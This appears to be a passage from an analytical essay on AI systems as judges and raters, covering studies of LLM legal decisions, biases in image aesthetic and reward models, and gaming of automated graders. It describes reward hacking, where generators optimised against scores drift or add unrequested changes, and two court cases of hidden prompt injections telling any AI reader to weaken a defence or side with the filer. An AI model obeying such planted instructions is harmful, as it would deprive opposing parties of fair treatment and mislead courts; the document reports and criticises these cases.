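GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, while the judges did so in 52% of cases. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also made no errors, but some other models departed from the law.

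The 52% figure could come from guessing or from following a fixed rule. A judge who tossed a coin between Kansas and Nebraska would be right about half the time. A judge who always applied the law of the place of the accident would be right in every Wyoming case and wrong in every South Dakota one. One state's law capped damages, and a judge who always chose the law without the cap would also be right in half the versions.

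*Law Matters Less Than We Thought* (Spamann and Klerman, 2023) reports that judges who should have applied the modern standard tended to follow the old rule, and that judges somewhat favoured the plaintiff. An earlier version of the study (Klerman and Spamann, 2021) found that many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap. Sympathy for the particular plaintiff or defendant had no detectable effect.

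These habits may not all be mistakes. *Silicon Formalism* counts any departure from the law as an error, but acknowledges that a judge applying a standard may be using the discretion the standard allows. The comparison also puts judges at a disadvantage, because a federal judge can normally take longer than 50 minutes and ask a law clerk to research a point like this. Klerman and Spamann published their study before GPT-5 existed, so the model's training data may have included the case and the discussion of its right answer.

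Even so, GPT-5's perfect score is good evidence that a model can apply settled law to clear facts. Many disputes depend on this kind of question, and a litigant in one of them has reason to prefer GPT-5 to a judge who is right half the time. The score is much weaker evidence about cases where witnesses contradict each other or the law is unsettled.

### Law or justice, as instructed

The largest of these studies, by Katz and Zamir (2026) in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. Its six experiments included about 50,000 decisions on short written cases in which a legal rule conflicted with a fair result.

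Suppose a tenant loses his deposit because he gave notice a day late. A human judge might enforce the deadline if he forgot but look for a way round it if he was in hospital, giving weight to both the rule and the circumstances. Katz and Zamir found that people balanced law and justice in this way but the models did not. The models largely ignored justice when instructed to follow the law, both in their decisions and in the reasoning they gave, and disregarded the legal rules when instructed to decide by what was just.

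When a model drops the rules because it was told to do justice, its behaviour follows the prompt rather than a fixed formalism. It seems to treat the instruction as a complete description of the job, which gives a great deal of power to whoever writes the prompt. If a justice ministry told every court's model to "apply the law", that one instruction would determine how much mercy all tenants could expect, which judges otherwise decide case by case.

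Prompting the models to consider sympathy for a litigant, or to predict what judges would decide, made them somewhat less formalistic, but they stayed far more rigid than people. Requiring the models to give reasons had little effect, although the same requirement does affect people. Courts rely on the duty to give reasons partly because it makes judges think again, so requiring a machine to explain its rulings may be a weaker safeguard than requiring a human to.

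Katz and Zamir also found much less noise in the models' decisions than in people's, but they discuss both the benefits and drawbacks of consistency. If a rule is badly drafted, inconsistent judges will enforce it in some cases and soften it in others. This is unfair to the people who get the harsher rulings, but it gives appeal courts and legislators examples of a different result.

All three models date from 2024 or 2025, and their makers have since released stronger ones. Greater capability won't necessarily make a model less formalist. In the choice-of-law experiment, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro followed the rule without exception.

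### Questions that the rules leave open

Models behave differently when a legal question asks what ordinary people would think. Much of the law depends on whether someone acted "reasonably", which no rule defines in advance. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2026) repeated three published studies of laypeople, using models to simulate nearly 10,000 decisions. The models reproduced several ways in which laypeople depart from what one would expect from legal doctrine, patterns that a strict formalist would have missed. For instance, when judging carelessness, the models gave more weight to what other people usually do than to the costs and benefits of a precaution.

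*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), the broadest recent test, compares 26 models with human participants on 25 judgements of reasonableness. It finds that the models' answers generally track people's but vary less, and that the models sometimes apply a flexible standard as if it were a fixed rule.

Uniformity matters even when a model agrees with the majority. Suppose someone falls on a broken step, and 60% of people think the company's delay in repairing it was reasonable. A jury of twelve random people would be unanimous for the company only about 0.2% of the time (0.6¹²), so almost every jury would have someone to argue the other side. If a model always gives the majority's answer, none of its twelve copies on a jury would argue for the person who fell.

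The models in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* also tended to favour the government and corporations more than people did. This bias may be small in any one case, but it could affect many cases, because the government is a party to every prosecution and companies are on one side of most consumer disputes. A model could agree with people in most cases and still disadvantage defendants if its disagreements usually went against them.

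Sympathy can also sway models. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) tested them for the halo effect, in which a person's prestige improves our opinion of his other qualities, and the virtuous victim effect, in which we think better of someone's character because another person has wronged him. The models showed a smaller halo effect than people but a larger virtuous victim effect. Sympathy for a defendant did not affect GPT-4o's decisions in the war-crimes case, but a model that overrates victims could still be unfair to the person accused of harming them. Results also varied between models and between runs of the same model.

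How someone asks the question can matter more than either bias. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes a federal appeals judge who asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. The judge found the answer helpful, although the case did not depend on it. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) argues against this use of models. It reports that changing a question's format can lead a model to a completely different interpretation, and that models' answers correlate only weakly or moderately with human judgements.

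This also limits what the choice-of-law result shows about consistency. GPT-5 always got the same kind of file right, but a lawyer might still change a model's answer by choosing how to frame the dispute.

### Error or judgement

Eric Posner thinks human departures from the rules are often a strength. Norton, a US bankruptcy judge, quotes his and Saran's argument that judges can depart from rules "when following them would produce bad outcomes". Posner and Saran add that GPT-4o decided almost as students do. Norton found it very funny that they then argue GPT-4o must be a worse judge than the professionals, unless we think students are better judges than professionals.

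Posner repeated the point in a lecture at the University of Chicago on 16 April 2026, asking his audience, "Would you want law students to be judges?" He attributed the models' formalism to their training data. In published opinions, judges give what he calls the "official story", in which a ruling follows from rules and precedents. They rarely mention the experience, politics or sense of fairness that may also have influenced them. A model trained on these opinions can imitate their style of reasoning without learning when a good judge would consider more than rules and precedents.

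He also doubts that a model's stated reasons produced its decision, and points out that human judges work within hierarchies and respond to social pressure in ways that would be hard to replicate in a machine. He expects judges to rely on AI quietly rather than be replaced by it. In a close case, he said, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

The argument from law students is the weakest part of his case. Professionals may be better judges than students overall, but not every difference between them is an improvement. A judge might be wiser than a student about when a rule is unjust but worse at reading an unfamiliar precedent.

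Spamann and Klöhn, whose experiment Posner and Saran repeated, by contrast call sympathy "bias". On this view, the judges made an error that GPT-4o avoided. The law has good reason to treat a defendant's appeal to the judge's feelings as irrelevant, since two people who did the same thing deserve the same result. Sympathy may also depend on the defendant's class, race or looks. If a rule is too harsh, a legislature can add an exception that applies to everyone, while a judge's sympathy helps only the defendants she likes.

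*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compares sentences given by GPT, Gemini and Claude with those of 123 retired judges in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied less than the judges' and were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. The study suggests that well-prompted models can therefore be more accurate than judges.

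A model's closeness to the judges' average shows accuracy only if that average is about right. Suppose three judges give sentences of 4, 8 and 12 years, and a model gives 10. The judges are on average 2.7 years away from their mean of 8, and the model is only 2 years away. But if the right sentence is 4 years, the model is wrong by 6 years and the judges by an average of 4.

Both sides tend to treat all departures from the law by human judges alike, although some are much easier to defend than others. One way to tell them apart would be to show each judge a plain statement of the law after she rules and ask whether she wants to change her decision. If she does, she made a mistake. If she stands by it, she should be able to give a reason that she would also accept for a litigant she dislikes.

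A South Dakota judge who applied Wyoming's approach would probably fail this test, since few people have strong moral views about choice of law. A judge who refused to cap an injured person's damages might pass it. In the war-crimes case, the answer would depend on whether a judge could openly defend treating a sympathetic defendant differently from an unsympathetic one. Katz and Zamir's experiments support Posner better than either of his own experiments does, because their participants were weighing a rule against the fairness of the result, which is harder to dismiss as an oversight or as sympathy for a likeable defendant.

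### Whether a machine's hearing seems fair

Psychologists have found that people obey the law partly because they think its procedures are fair, so courts have a practical reason to care whether a hearing before a machine seems fair, even if the ruling is correct. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) tested perceptions of fairness in two experiments with a large sample of Americans. Participants read about a consumer arbitration, a bail decision or a sentencing. The researchers varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether the person affected had a hearing, and whether the decision was interpretable, meaning that a person could understand how the judge had reached it.

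Participants rated proceedings with human judges as fairer than those with AI judges. A hearing improved ratings of both, so participants saw some point in speaking to a machine. Interpretable decisions also narrowed the gap. An AI judge that offered a hearing or a clearer decision could seem about as fair as a human judge who did not.

This comparison is relevant where the alternative to a machine is a hurried decision based on written documents. It would not reassure someone who now gets a full hearing before a human judge and would have to accept a hearing before a machine instead.

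The experiments also suggest that people's preference for human judges depended more on beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness than on whether the litigant had a voice or the judge understood his position. Chen and colleagues infer that the gap may shrink or disappear where courts can show that machines are more accurate. They call this part of the analysis exploratory, and it applies best to decisions with at least a partial ground truth, such as bail.

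The participants read short descriptions and had nothing at stake. Someone facing prison might care much more about whether a person had listened to him. The experiments also predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and people who have since used chatbots may trust machine judges more or less than the participants did.

Making a hearing seem fair is also easier than making it fair. Letting litigants speak to an AI judge could raise its fairness ratings even if nothing they said affected the ruling. To check whether the testimony matters, the court could run the model on the same file with and without it, and then with one important fact in the testimony changed. If the ruling never changes, the litigant had no chance to influence it by speaking.

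## What aesthetic scoring systems reward

Researchers could check GPT-5's choice-of-law rulings against the law, but they have no comparable standard for beauty. The meaning of a beauty score therefore depends on who rated the examples and how the developer combined their ratings. Taylor and colleagues pieced together these details for the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor from its code, its training data and an unlisted YouTube video they found through LAION's chat server.

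### How the LAION predictor was made

Christoph Schuhmann, a German high-school teacher who founded LAION, built the predictor on his own. By Schuhmann's account, his first version learned from only 5,000 rated pictures. The version that Taylor and colleagues audited learned from about 429,000, in three collections:

- **AVA** (60% of the pictures), the database of contest photographs, comes from an English-language site whose members rated the entries between 2002 and 2012.
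- **Simulacra Aesthetic Captions** (34%) holds AI-generated pictures that 294 AI enthusiasts rated. The 50 most active gave 87.4% of the ratings.
- **LAION-Logos** (6%) holds pictures from the web, which 18 volunteers rated to help the predictor deal with images that contain text.

In the two smaller collections, a typical picture had a single rating. The documentation for Simulacra Aesthetic Captions warns that the raters probably lived mostly in the United States and Europe and their taste would lean towards "STEM, fantasy, nerdy, esoteric". Schuhmann picked the predictor's design "just from visual inspection" of the results and used each collection once because that suited his taste.

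The three sets of ratings also measure different things. The AI enthusiasts and volunteers rated each picture by itself, while members of the contest site compared entries on the same theme. Photographs for gloomy themes such as fear tended to get lower marks. So a prize-winning picture of fear could have a lower average than a mediocre picture of the sky, and a model trained on the raw averages may learn to give pictures of fear lower scores.

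LAION was open about these limits. In *Collaboration between LAION and the Stable Horde*, Thoukydidis and hlky call the rating collections limited and announce a plan to gather more. Schuhmann asked for volunteers to improve on his work, but by January 2026 LAION had not released a new aesthetic model.

By then the predictor had shaped other people's systems. LAION used it to score 5.86 billion pictures from the web and released those with English captions in subsets by score. About 1.2 billion scored at least 4.5, and only about 625,000 scored at least 6.5. Stable Diffusion's first version used a cut-off of 5. But researchers often use the 6.5 subset to refine generators, and many treat 6.5 as the mark of a high-quality image.

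Pictures whose captions mention women were more likely than average to reach 6.5, and those whose captions mention men or LGBTQ+ people were less likely. Captions are an imperfect guide to what a picture shows, because people often leave out what they take for granted. A high score also had a drawback for artists. Many of the pictures above 6.5 came from sites such as DeviantArt and Redbubble, where independent artists show or sell their work, and these artists now compete with the image generators.

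### What passed and what failed

Taylor and colleagues ran the predictor on 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 of them, or 0.07%, scored 6.5 or more. The results for some of the museum's departments were:

| Department | Images | Scored 6.5 or more | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 35 | 5.73 |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 60 | 4.93 |
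| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 1 | 4.72 |
| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 0 | 4.71 |
| Medieval Art | 6,887 | 0 | 4.70 |
| Egyptian Art | 13,269 | 0 | 4.65 |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 0 | 4.56 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 0 | 4.29 |

Taylor and colleagues see an "imperial gaze" in which the predictor scores all art by white, Western taste. They acknowledge another possible explanation, that it gives higher scores to flat, realistic pictures than to photographs of objects. The table suggests that this matters a great deal, because Medieval Art and European Sculpture consist largely of European objects, yet only one of their combined 44,596 images passed. A museum's photograph of a chalice or a vase looks little like an entry in a photography contest, wherever the object comes from.

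Some non-Western pictures also passed. Sixty of the 177 works that passed were Japanese woodblock prints, and two Japanese artists, Hokusai and Hiroshige, made 55 of the 177. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare similar works from different cultures, such as Persian miniatures and European paintings of similar size. The museum results show that the predictor is a poor guide to the world's art, but we can't tell from them how much of the gap is due to culture.

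The second test avoids most of this problem because it uses WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of visual art whose 81,444 images are mostly of paintings by Western artists. Of 214 works by Edouard Cortès, a French painter of city streets, 208 scored at least 6.5, compared with one of Picasso's 762 and none of Dalí's 479. None of the 4,968 abstract paintings reached that score. Since nearly all of these works are flat pictures from one broad tradition, realism and subject matter seem to explain the gap.

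The high marks for cityscapes may be due in large part to two painters of city streets, Cortès and Antoine Blanchard. Together they had 376 passes, while only 539 cityscapes passed in the whole collection.

These results depend heavily on the cut-off. Picasso's median score is 5.51 and Dalí's is 5.17, so at least half of each artist's pictures would have met Stable Diffusion's cut-off. At least half of the Egyptian, Islamic, and Greek and Roman images would have fallen below even that cut-off. The audit measured how the predictor scores these works, not how many were missing from the generator's training data.

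The predictor's raters might well have disliked Dalí's work, so a low score for it isn't strictly an error either. But Taylor and colleagues say "photorealism" describes what the predictor measures more accurately than "aesthetic quality" does.

Newer systems deal with part of the problem. Baidu's *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026) describes a generator whose developers sorted its training pictures into 10,000 categories, then used beauty scores to decide how often to train on each picture. A photograph of a vase is therefore compared mainly with other pictures of vases. But categories with higher average scores also got more weight, so the same bias can return between categories. Baidu trained its own scoring model, partly because it found that LAION's scores AI-generated pictures too highly. Its raters chose which of two pictures looked "more aesthetically pleasing", a criterion that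 doesn't specify whose taste counts.

### When the score becomes a target

Filtering can only choose among pictures that already exist. A reward model can change the pictures themselves. An image generator usually starts with random noise and turns it into a picture that fits the user's prompt. Developers can retrain the generator to produce higher-scoring pictures, or leave it alone and search for better noise each time:

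1. The generator turns some noise into a picture.
2. The reward model scores the picture.
3. Software calculates which small changes to the noise would raise the score, and makes them.
4. The cycle repeats, perhaps 20 times.

Optimising pictures for an aesthetic score favours whatever raises the score, whether or not it improves the picture. In an experiment with animal prompts, *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) optimised an aesthetic score without any safeguard. The score rose, but scores from two other reward models, not used in the optimisation, steadily fell. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) shows what such a decline can look like. Late in training, the generator added people nobody had requested, and its pictures drifted towards the style of animation.

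A common safeguard penalises the generator for moving too far from its original behaviour. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) finds that this penalty mostly delays faults rather than preventing them. When runs with and without the penalty reached similar scores, they showed similar faults, such as defaulting to the styles and colours that the reward model scores highly. Optimising several rewards at once helped more.

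Raising an aesthetic score need not make a system's pictures much less varied. *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) trained a system to choose noise that raised an aesthetic score, and its pictures kept more than 99% of their original variety on two measures. This is good evidence that the loss of variety depends on the method used to raise the score. But both measures compare the pictures with one another, so they might not detect a change that all the pictures share, such as becoming glossier.

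### A request for an ugly picture

Users sometimes want a picture that most people would not call beautiful. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested whether reward models can recognise which picture fits such a request. They took 300 captions of everyday scenes and had a language model rewrite them to ask for qualities that raters usually mark down, such as blur, gloom or clutter. Generators then made a picture from each original and each rewritten caption. For each pair, the reward models had to choose the picture that better fitted the rewritten caption.

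One rewritten caption described a dim street with a barely visible red bus, to suggest loneliness and anxiety. HPSv3, a reward model trained on human preferences, gave 11.89 to a picture that matched this caption and 14.56 to a conventional picture of a bus. Across the whole test, it scored the better match higher only 38.1% of the time. Other reward models did better, with 56.5% for its predecessor HPSv2.1 and 85.1% for PickScore.

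BLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions but not on preferences, got 96.5% right, so the captions were not too hard for a machine to follow. A large language model chose the answers counted as right, but its choices agreed strongly with those of human raters in a separate check.

Generators trained to make pleasing pictures can have the same fault. Developers trained DanceFlux, a version of the generator Flux, partly on HPSv2.1 scores. In about 64% of cases, its picture for the rewritten caption showed the requested qualities no better than its picture for the ordinary caption. Google's Nano Banana followed such requests far more closely and also made conventionally attractive pictures, so developers don't have to choose between the two.

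Guo and colleagues also scored real paintings. HPSv3 gave Edvard Munch's *The Scream* 5.23, whereas typical high-scoring AI images get about 10 to 15. A Renoir flower study, which few people would call ugly, got 8.44, so the anguish in *The Scream* can explain only part of its low score. HPSv3 learned mainly from AI images and photographs, so it may score paintings of any kind badly. Guo and colleagues accept that the training data doesn't match the paintings but think this does not excuse the result. If a developer trains an image generator on these scores, the training will discourage such paintings, whatever made them score low.

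They concede that none of this is a technical failure, because developers built the models to predict general preference, and they do. The instructions to raters support this point. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the people who ranked pictures for HPSv2 had to put image quality ahead of fit with the prompt, so a model that learned from their rankings should be expected to choose the handsome bus.

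The concession makes the objection harder to meet, because a more accurate model would not resolve it. Guo and colleagues object to the choice of average taste as the target, and they say that the better a model predicts it, the more troublesome the model is. A perfect predictor might mark down *The Scream* even more reliably.

### What happens to people in the pictures

In a paper at the computer-vision conference CVPR 2026, Magid and colleagues studied a more serious side effect. They took plain prompts such as "a photo of a Black female holding a cellphone" and used several reward models to search for noise that would produce higher-scoring images. They then used an automatic classifier to check the images for sexual content.

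With PickScore, the share of pictures that the classifier flagged rose by 19 percentage points for female subjects and by 7 for male subjects. Exposed skin also increased 2.3 times as much for women, although none of the prompts had asked for either change.

In a second experiment, on race, the researchers found noise that would produce, for example, an Asian woman when the prompt said only "a photo of a doctor". They then optimised the picture and classified the person again. Of the pictures that first showed someone who was not white, the software classified 89.2% as showing a white person after optimisation with HPS, 76.1% with ImageReward, and 36.2% with CLIP, which measures how well a picture matches its caption.

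When the researchers searched instead for noise that *lowered* the score, people who were not white mostly stayed that way. This is evidence against the possibility that the original noise was so fragile that any disturbance would return the picture to the generator's usual white doctor. The exact percentages are less certain, because the classification relied on an image model that makes mistakes.

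Ratings of attractive faces may explain some of these changes. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) showed 47 people sets of four faces and told them that all were AI-generated, though half were real photographs. People tended to rank the real faces they found more attractive above the other real faces, a preference that differences in generator quality could not explain because no generator had made those images.

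Four of the five preference models tested had a similar bias. Using HPSv2.1 to optimise a generator's output for the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" raised the average attractiveness of the faces from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, as estimated by another model.

LAION's predictor did not show this pattern. Mannering and colleagues treat it as a control that did not learn from human preferences, but it was trained on human ratings. Their results therefore suggest that ratings do not always carry this bias, and that the kind of picture and the question raters are asked may matter.

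### Fidelity instead of demographics

*Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (Xu, 2026) offers a more innocent explanation for some of these biases. Audits often compare pictures of different people, which may also differ in lighting or composition. Xu instead started with 210 photographs of real faces and changed only the skin tone, making it lighter or darker in small steps. If a scoring model favoured light skin, its scores should rise as the skin became lighter and fall as it became darker.

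LAION's predictor and PickScore gave their highest scores near the original photograph and lower scores as the skin was made lighter or darker. Changing the brightness of everything except the skin lowered the scores by a similar amount. Xu concludes that these two models mainly penalise departures from the original, which he calls a fidelity preference. Neither model was given the original when it scored an altered version, so each must have responded to something in the altered picture, perhaps unnatural light.

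LAION's predictor gave clearly higher scores to darker skin in AI-generated faces, but very slightly lower scores in real ones. Xu attributes the higher scores to the way the generator renders different skin tones. The difference is a good reason not to draw conclusions about real people from synthetic pictures alone.

This defence is weaker for reward models, which developers mostly use on synthetic pictures. When Xu had LAION's predictor choose the best of four versions of a generated face, the chosen face's skin was about one level darker on a six-level scale. A user would get a darker face whether the cause was how the model scores skin tone or how the generator lights faces.

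The explanation has other limits. It held for only two of the four scoring models, and even PickScore gave higher marks to heavily blurred photographs. Xu tested skin lightness, but race also involves hair and facial features. He says his results neither confirm nor refute those of Magid and colleagues. His experiment also does not deal with women losing their clothes.

Xu's findings rebut the narrower charge that LAION's predictor rewards light or dark skin as such, at least in real photographs. But they support the larger objection about art. Xu cites the conclusion of Taylor and colleagues that the predictor measures photorealism, and he regards his own results as evidence for it. A model that gives lower scores to images that depart from a natural-looking photograph would tend to mark down a Picasso whether or not the painting is good.

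### Technical, plural and personal scores

Developers could respond by claiming less for their scores. The most cautious option is to score only technical faults, such as noise or damage from compression. This gives the score a ground truth, because a developer who adds noise to a clean picture knows how much was added.

Deciding what counts as a fault still takes some judgement. Blur is a defect in a passport photograph but may be exactly what the photographer wanted in a picture of a racing cyclist. Guo and colleagues argue that, of the 12 qualities they drew on, only lack of clarity could be considered a technical flaw, and that even this is often deliberate. In such cases, a system could check whether the user had asked for blur.

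It is also hard to keep taste out of the ratings. Mannering and colleagues told some participants to rank faces by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference". The first instruction reduced the advantage of attractive faces but didn't remove it. They also tried correcting the scores afterwards, by estimating each face's attractiveness and subtracting its effect. For HPSv3's scores on pictures from one generator, this cut the correlation with attractiveness from 0.33 to 0.09. The method only works on a bias that somebody has already noticed and can measure, so it leaves other biases in place.

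**Plural scores**, one for each group of raters, would keep different standards apart. Suppose photographers rate picture A 9, B 2 and C 6, while abstract painters rate A 2, B 9 and C 6. A single average puts C first with 6, ahead of A and B with 5.5 each, though C is neither group's favourite. Separate scores would put A first for the photographers and B first for the painters.

Taylor and colleagues favour scores that describe a picture, such as how photorealistic it is or how well it represents a particular visual culture, without implying that a higher score is better. They doubt companies will want such scores, because it is easier to advertise the best generator than the best one for a certain purpose. Someone would also have to choose which standards to score, and a tradition with few raters could be left out again.

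Personal scores predict what one user would like. Guo and colleagues want users to be able to turn aesthetic tuning down or off. They accept general taste as the default, provided the generator follows a user's request for something else. This removes much of the conflict with people who defend popular defaults, since someone who just wants a nice picture of a bus will still get one.

Flux Krea handled the unusual requests better than any other version of Flux tested, which is somewhat encouraging because its developers tuned it to their own team's taste instead of the public's. But it also started from a less heavily tuned model, so the team's taste may not explain the result.

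A personal score has to learn from the user's earlier choices, so it could keep her from moving beyond them. Hume describes a reader who prefers Ovid when young and Tacitus when older. With a personal score, that reader would keep getting Ovid until he looked for something else.

Plural and personal scores are good answers to the complaint that one group's taste governs everyone's pictures. Developers who adopt them give up the claim that a single number can measure how beautiful a picture is, as the critics wanted. They can still offer a useful product, just as a bookshop can recommend novels without ranking them by quality.

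They work less well when many people have to share one decision. The organisers of a photography contest would still have to choose whose taste decides the winner. A generator's developers face a similar choice before they have any users, when they decide which pictures it will learn from. If their filter leaves out most images of Egyptian sculpture, the generator will have trained on very few of them, whatever preferences a user later sets.

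## How automated raters are gamed

An image generator trained against an aesthetic score can produce pictures that score higher and look worse. A student who works out what an essay-marking program responds to can likewise supply it without writing a better essay. The economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in 1975, when he observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody uses it for control. Goodhart's law is better known in a later paraphrase by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

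### Why a sound measure stops working

Suppose in ordinary exams every extra 100 words goes with one extra mark, because students who know more have more to write. A program trained on examiners' marks learns this link and at first works fairly well. Then a tutor notices the pattern and tells half the class to add 300 words of padding. An essay that deserves 5 marks now gets 8, and beats an unpadded essay that deserves 7. Length was a guide to knowledge only while students had no reason to pad.

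If every student padded their essays, the ranking would be the same as if no one had, and the only harm would be a lot of tedious prose. In practice, only some students learn that padding raises marks, so marks depend partly on who can afford a tutor who teaches this.

A developer can respond by choosing features that are harder to fake. If a program looks for evidence instead of counting words, a cheat has to invent evidence, which takes more effort. If the features are hard enough to fake, learning to write well becomes the easiest way to get a high score, and gaming does no harm.

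Without ground truth, it is hard to know whether a rater has reached that point. Suppose a program predicts which defendants will come back to court, and lawyers learn that it favours clients who mention a steady job. If the coached clients then miss more hearings than the program predicted, the court can see the gap within months. An undeserved mark for a painting or a moral argument has no such later outcome to check it against. The gamed work may even be used to train the next version, as an example of work that deserves a high mark. A second rater might disagree with the first, but the disagreement alone doesn't show which of them was gamed.

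People also have more reason to game a rater that judges more people. A tutor who spends 200 hours studying one examiner's preferences can sell what she learns to that examiner's 30 students for $5 each and earn $150. If she spends the same 200 hours on a program that marks 100,000 students, she could earn up to $500,000. A program used everywhere therefore has to be much harder to game than a human examiner to be equally trustworthy, even though a single repair stops the trick everywhere.

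A hidden instruction is meant to replace the standard by which the rater judges, whereas padding imitates a good essay. A language model may follow such an instruction, which a program that counts words can't do.

### Essays that mean nothing

Automated essay scoring started with substitutes that are subject to Goodhart's law. Ellis Page, who developed the first scoring program in the 1960s, called the qualities that examiners care about "trins", for intrinsic, and their measurable substitutes "proxes", for approximations. For example, an essay's length could be a substitute for its fluency.

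Les Perelman, a writing teacher at MIT, showed that automated raters could give high scores to meaningless essays. In 2014 he and a group of students built the BABEL generator, a program that takes up to three keywords and produces a grammatical essay with no meaning. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that a commercial marking program gave a BABEL essay on privacy 5.4 out of 6. The essay included the claim that privacy "has not been and undoubtedly never will be lauded, precarious, and decent". BABEL essays also earned high marks from e-rater, the program the Educational Testing Service uses on the GRE, an American exam for graduate school admission.

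No candidate could take BABEL into the exam room, and the GRE also had human readers, who would have spotted the nonsense. Researchers at the Educational Testing Service later built a detector for BABEL essays. But it looks only for BABEL's output, so a student who had memorised impressive words and empty transitions could still exploit the same weakness. Perelman showed that these programs could give an essay a high mark regardless of what it meant, but he didn't measure how many real candidates took advantage of this.

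Language models are much better at recognising nonsense. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026), Deng, Farber and colleagues had Qwen 2.5, an open model from 2024, mark short answers to science questions. They then replaced the students' answers with fixed text, which was either an empty reply such as "I don't know", an attempt to persuade the grader to give a good mark, or an imitation of the grading system's own format. The model rejected over 90% of these replacements.

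That is a considerable improvement on giving 5.4 out of 6 to gibberish, but the test was easy because the grader had a reference answer, which a marker of essays about privacy does not, and because the fake answers contained no science. A more tempting fraud would be to add a manipulative sentence to a mediocre answer, which the experiment didn't test. A failure rate just under 10% is also not negligible, since up to 100 students might succeed if 1,000 tried.

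When the answer was nearly empty, the model sometimes reconstructed a correct explanation from the reference answer and gave the student credit for it. At other times it treated a boast about the answer's quality as the student's own comment and awarded partial marks. A human marker can be too generous in either case, but would probably not credit a student with an explanation the marker had taken from the marking guide.

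Deng and colleagues also changed the wording of genuine answers. Replacing words with synonyms reduced the model's accuracy more than typing errors or paraphrases did. Some of these changes altered the meaning or broke the grammar, so the model was sometimes right to mark the answer down. Still, a grader that resists commands can be sensitive to vocabulary, which students can study openly.

Other models have done worse without a reference answer. Deng and colleagues cite 2025 work by Zheng and colleagues, who entered a "null model", which gives the same output whatever the question, in contests judged by language models. The null model won surprisingly often. Developers use such contests to compare chatbots, so a high ranking may partly reflect skill at pleasing the judge.

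### Two hidden instructions in court

On 12 May 2026, a labour court in Parauapebas, in the Brazilian state of Pará, fined two lawyers for hiding an instruction in a petition. Their client, a former farm machinery driver, was suing his ex-employer for overtime and other payments. The lawyers had instructed any AI that read the petition to oppose it only superficially and leave its documents unchallenged.

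The judge and the lawyers disagreed about whose AI this was meant for. TNOnline's *Advogadas são multadas por tentativa de manipular IA para obter vantagem* quotes the ruling, in which the judge named two possible targets, the opposing party's AI system, which might produce a weak defence, and the court's own, which might produce a compromised draft judgment. O Liberal's *OAB do Pará suspende advogadas que usaram 'código invisível' para enganar IA* reports that the lawyers replied that they had aimed only at the defence, which other lawyers write, and had wanted to protect their client from AI.

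The wording partly supports their account, because a defendant's lawyer, not a judge, opposes a petition. But the account is a poor excuse, because if the trick had worked as they describe, the employer would have lost a proper defence without knowing why. The instruction also applied to any AI that read the file, and the court had one.

That system, Galileu, helps judges in Brazil's labour courts analyse documents and draft decisions. It raised an alert and blocked the suspicious text, and the judge then made the words visible. He fined the lawyers 10% of the value of the claim, half the legal maximum. Tarde's *Advogadas são condenadas e afastadas após uso de IA em ação judicial* puts the fine at R$84,250.08. The state bar suspended both lawyers for 30 days. They said they would appeal, and one said she hadn't had access to the file before the judgment.

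The instruction did not affect the ruling, because the employer never filed a defence for it to weaken. The worker won part of his claim. Sagin explains in *Quando a petição vira armadilha* that the judge still held the attempt punishable because the offence was complete once the lawyers filed the document.

The second case came from the Superior Court of Connecticut. Matthew Elliott, who had no lawyer, was suing the New York Bariatric Group over alleged discrimination and breaches of privacy. In July 2026 he filed motions with hidden text instructing any AI to agree with him and to treat a clerk's earlier decision as a mistake. Judge Walter Spader found the hidden text without any software, after noticing odd white space while reading the filings on paper (Bush and Gray, 2026, *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*).

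Elliott told the court he was auditing its AI systems. Some of the court's orders had consisted only of the word "DENIED", and he wanted to know whether anyone was reading what he wrote. He later argued to 404 Media, in *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, that the hidden text could not have harmed anyone, because it would do nothing if the court used no AI and would reveal the use of AI if it did.

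This argument is flawed because Elliott's text asked for a ruling in his favour, which an instruction written only to expose the use of AI would not need to do. If the court's system had obeyed, the other side would have lost the ruling because of his test. Spader observed that Elliott could have raised the matter in plain, visible words. Elliott hid more text in filings after the court warned him, although these later messages were mostly jokes.

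On 6 August, Spader required Elliott to file on paper instead of electronically, but let the lawsuit continue. The hidden text "had no impact on a ruling", the judge wrote, because the court does not use AI to review filings. He compared the text to a private message to the judge, which the other side can't answer because it doesn't know the message exists. He also asked his readers to imagine a party's software secretly contacting a juror. If chatbots served as jurors, as they did in the mock trial in North Carolina, a party could secretly contact them through any exhibit.

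Spader's decision also identifies a gap in the rules. Connecticut had recently required people to verify citations and evidence that AI produced for their filings, but that rule doesn't cover tampering with an AI's input, as Elliott had done. The same gap would weaken a judge's review of a machine's draft. She could confirm that every case it cites exists and still miss that a hidden instruction had led the machine to leave out the defendant's best argument.

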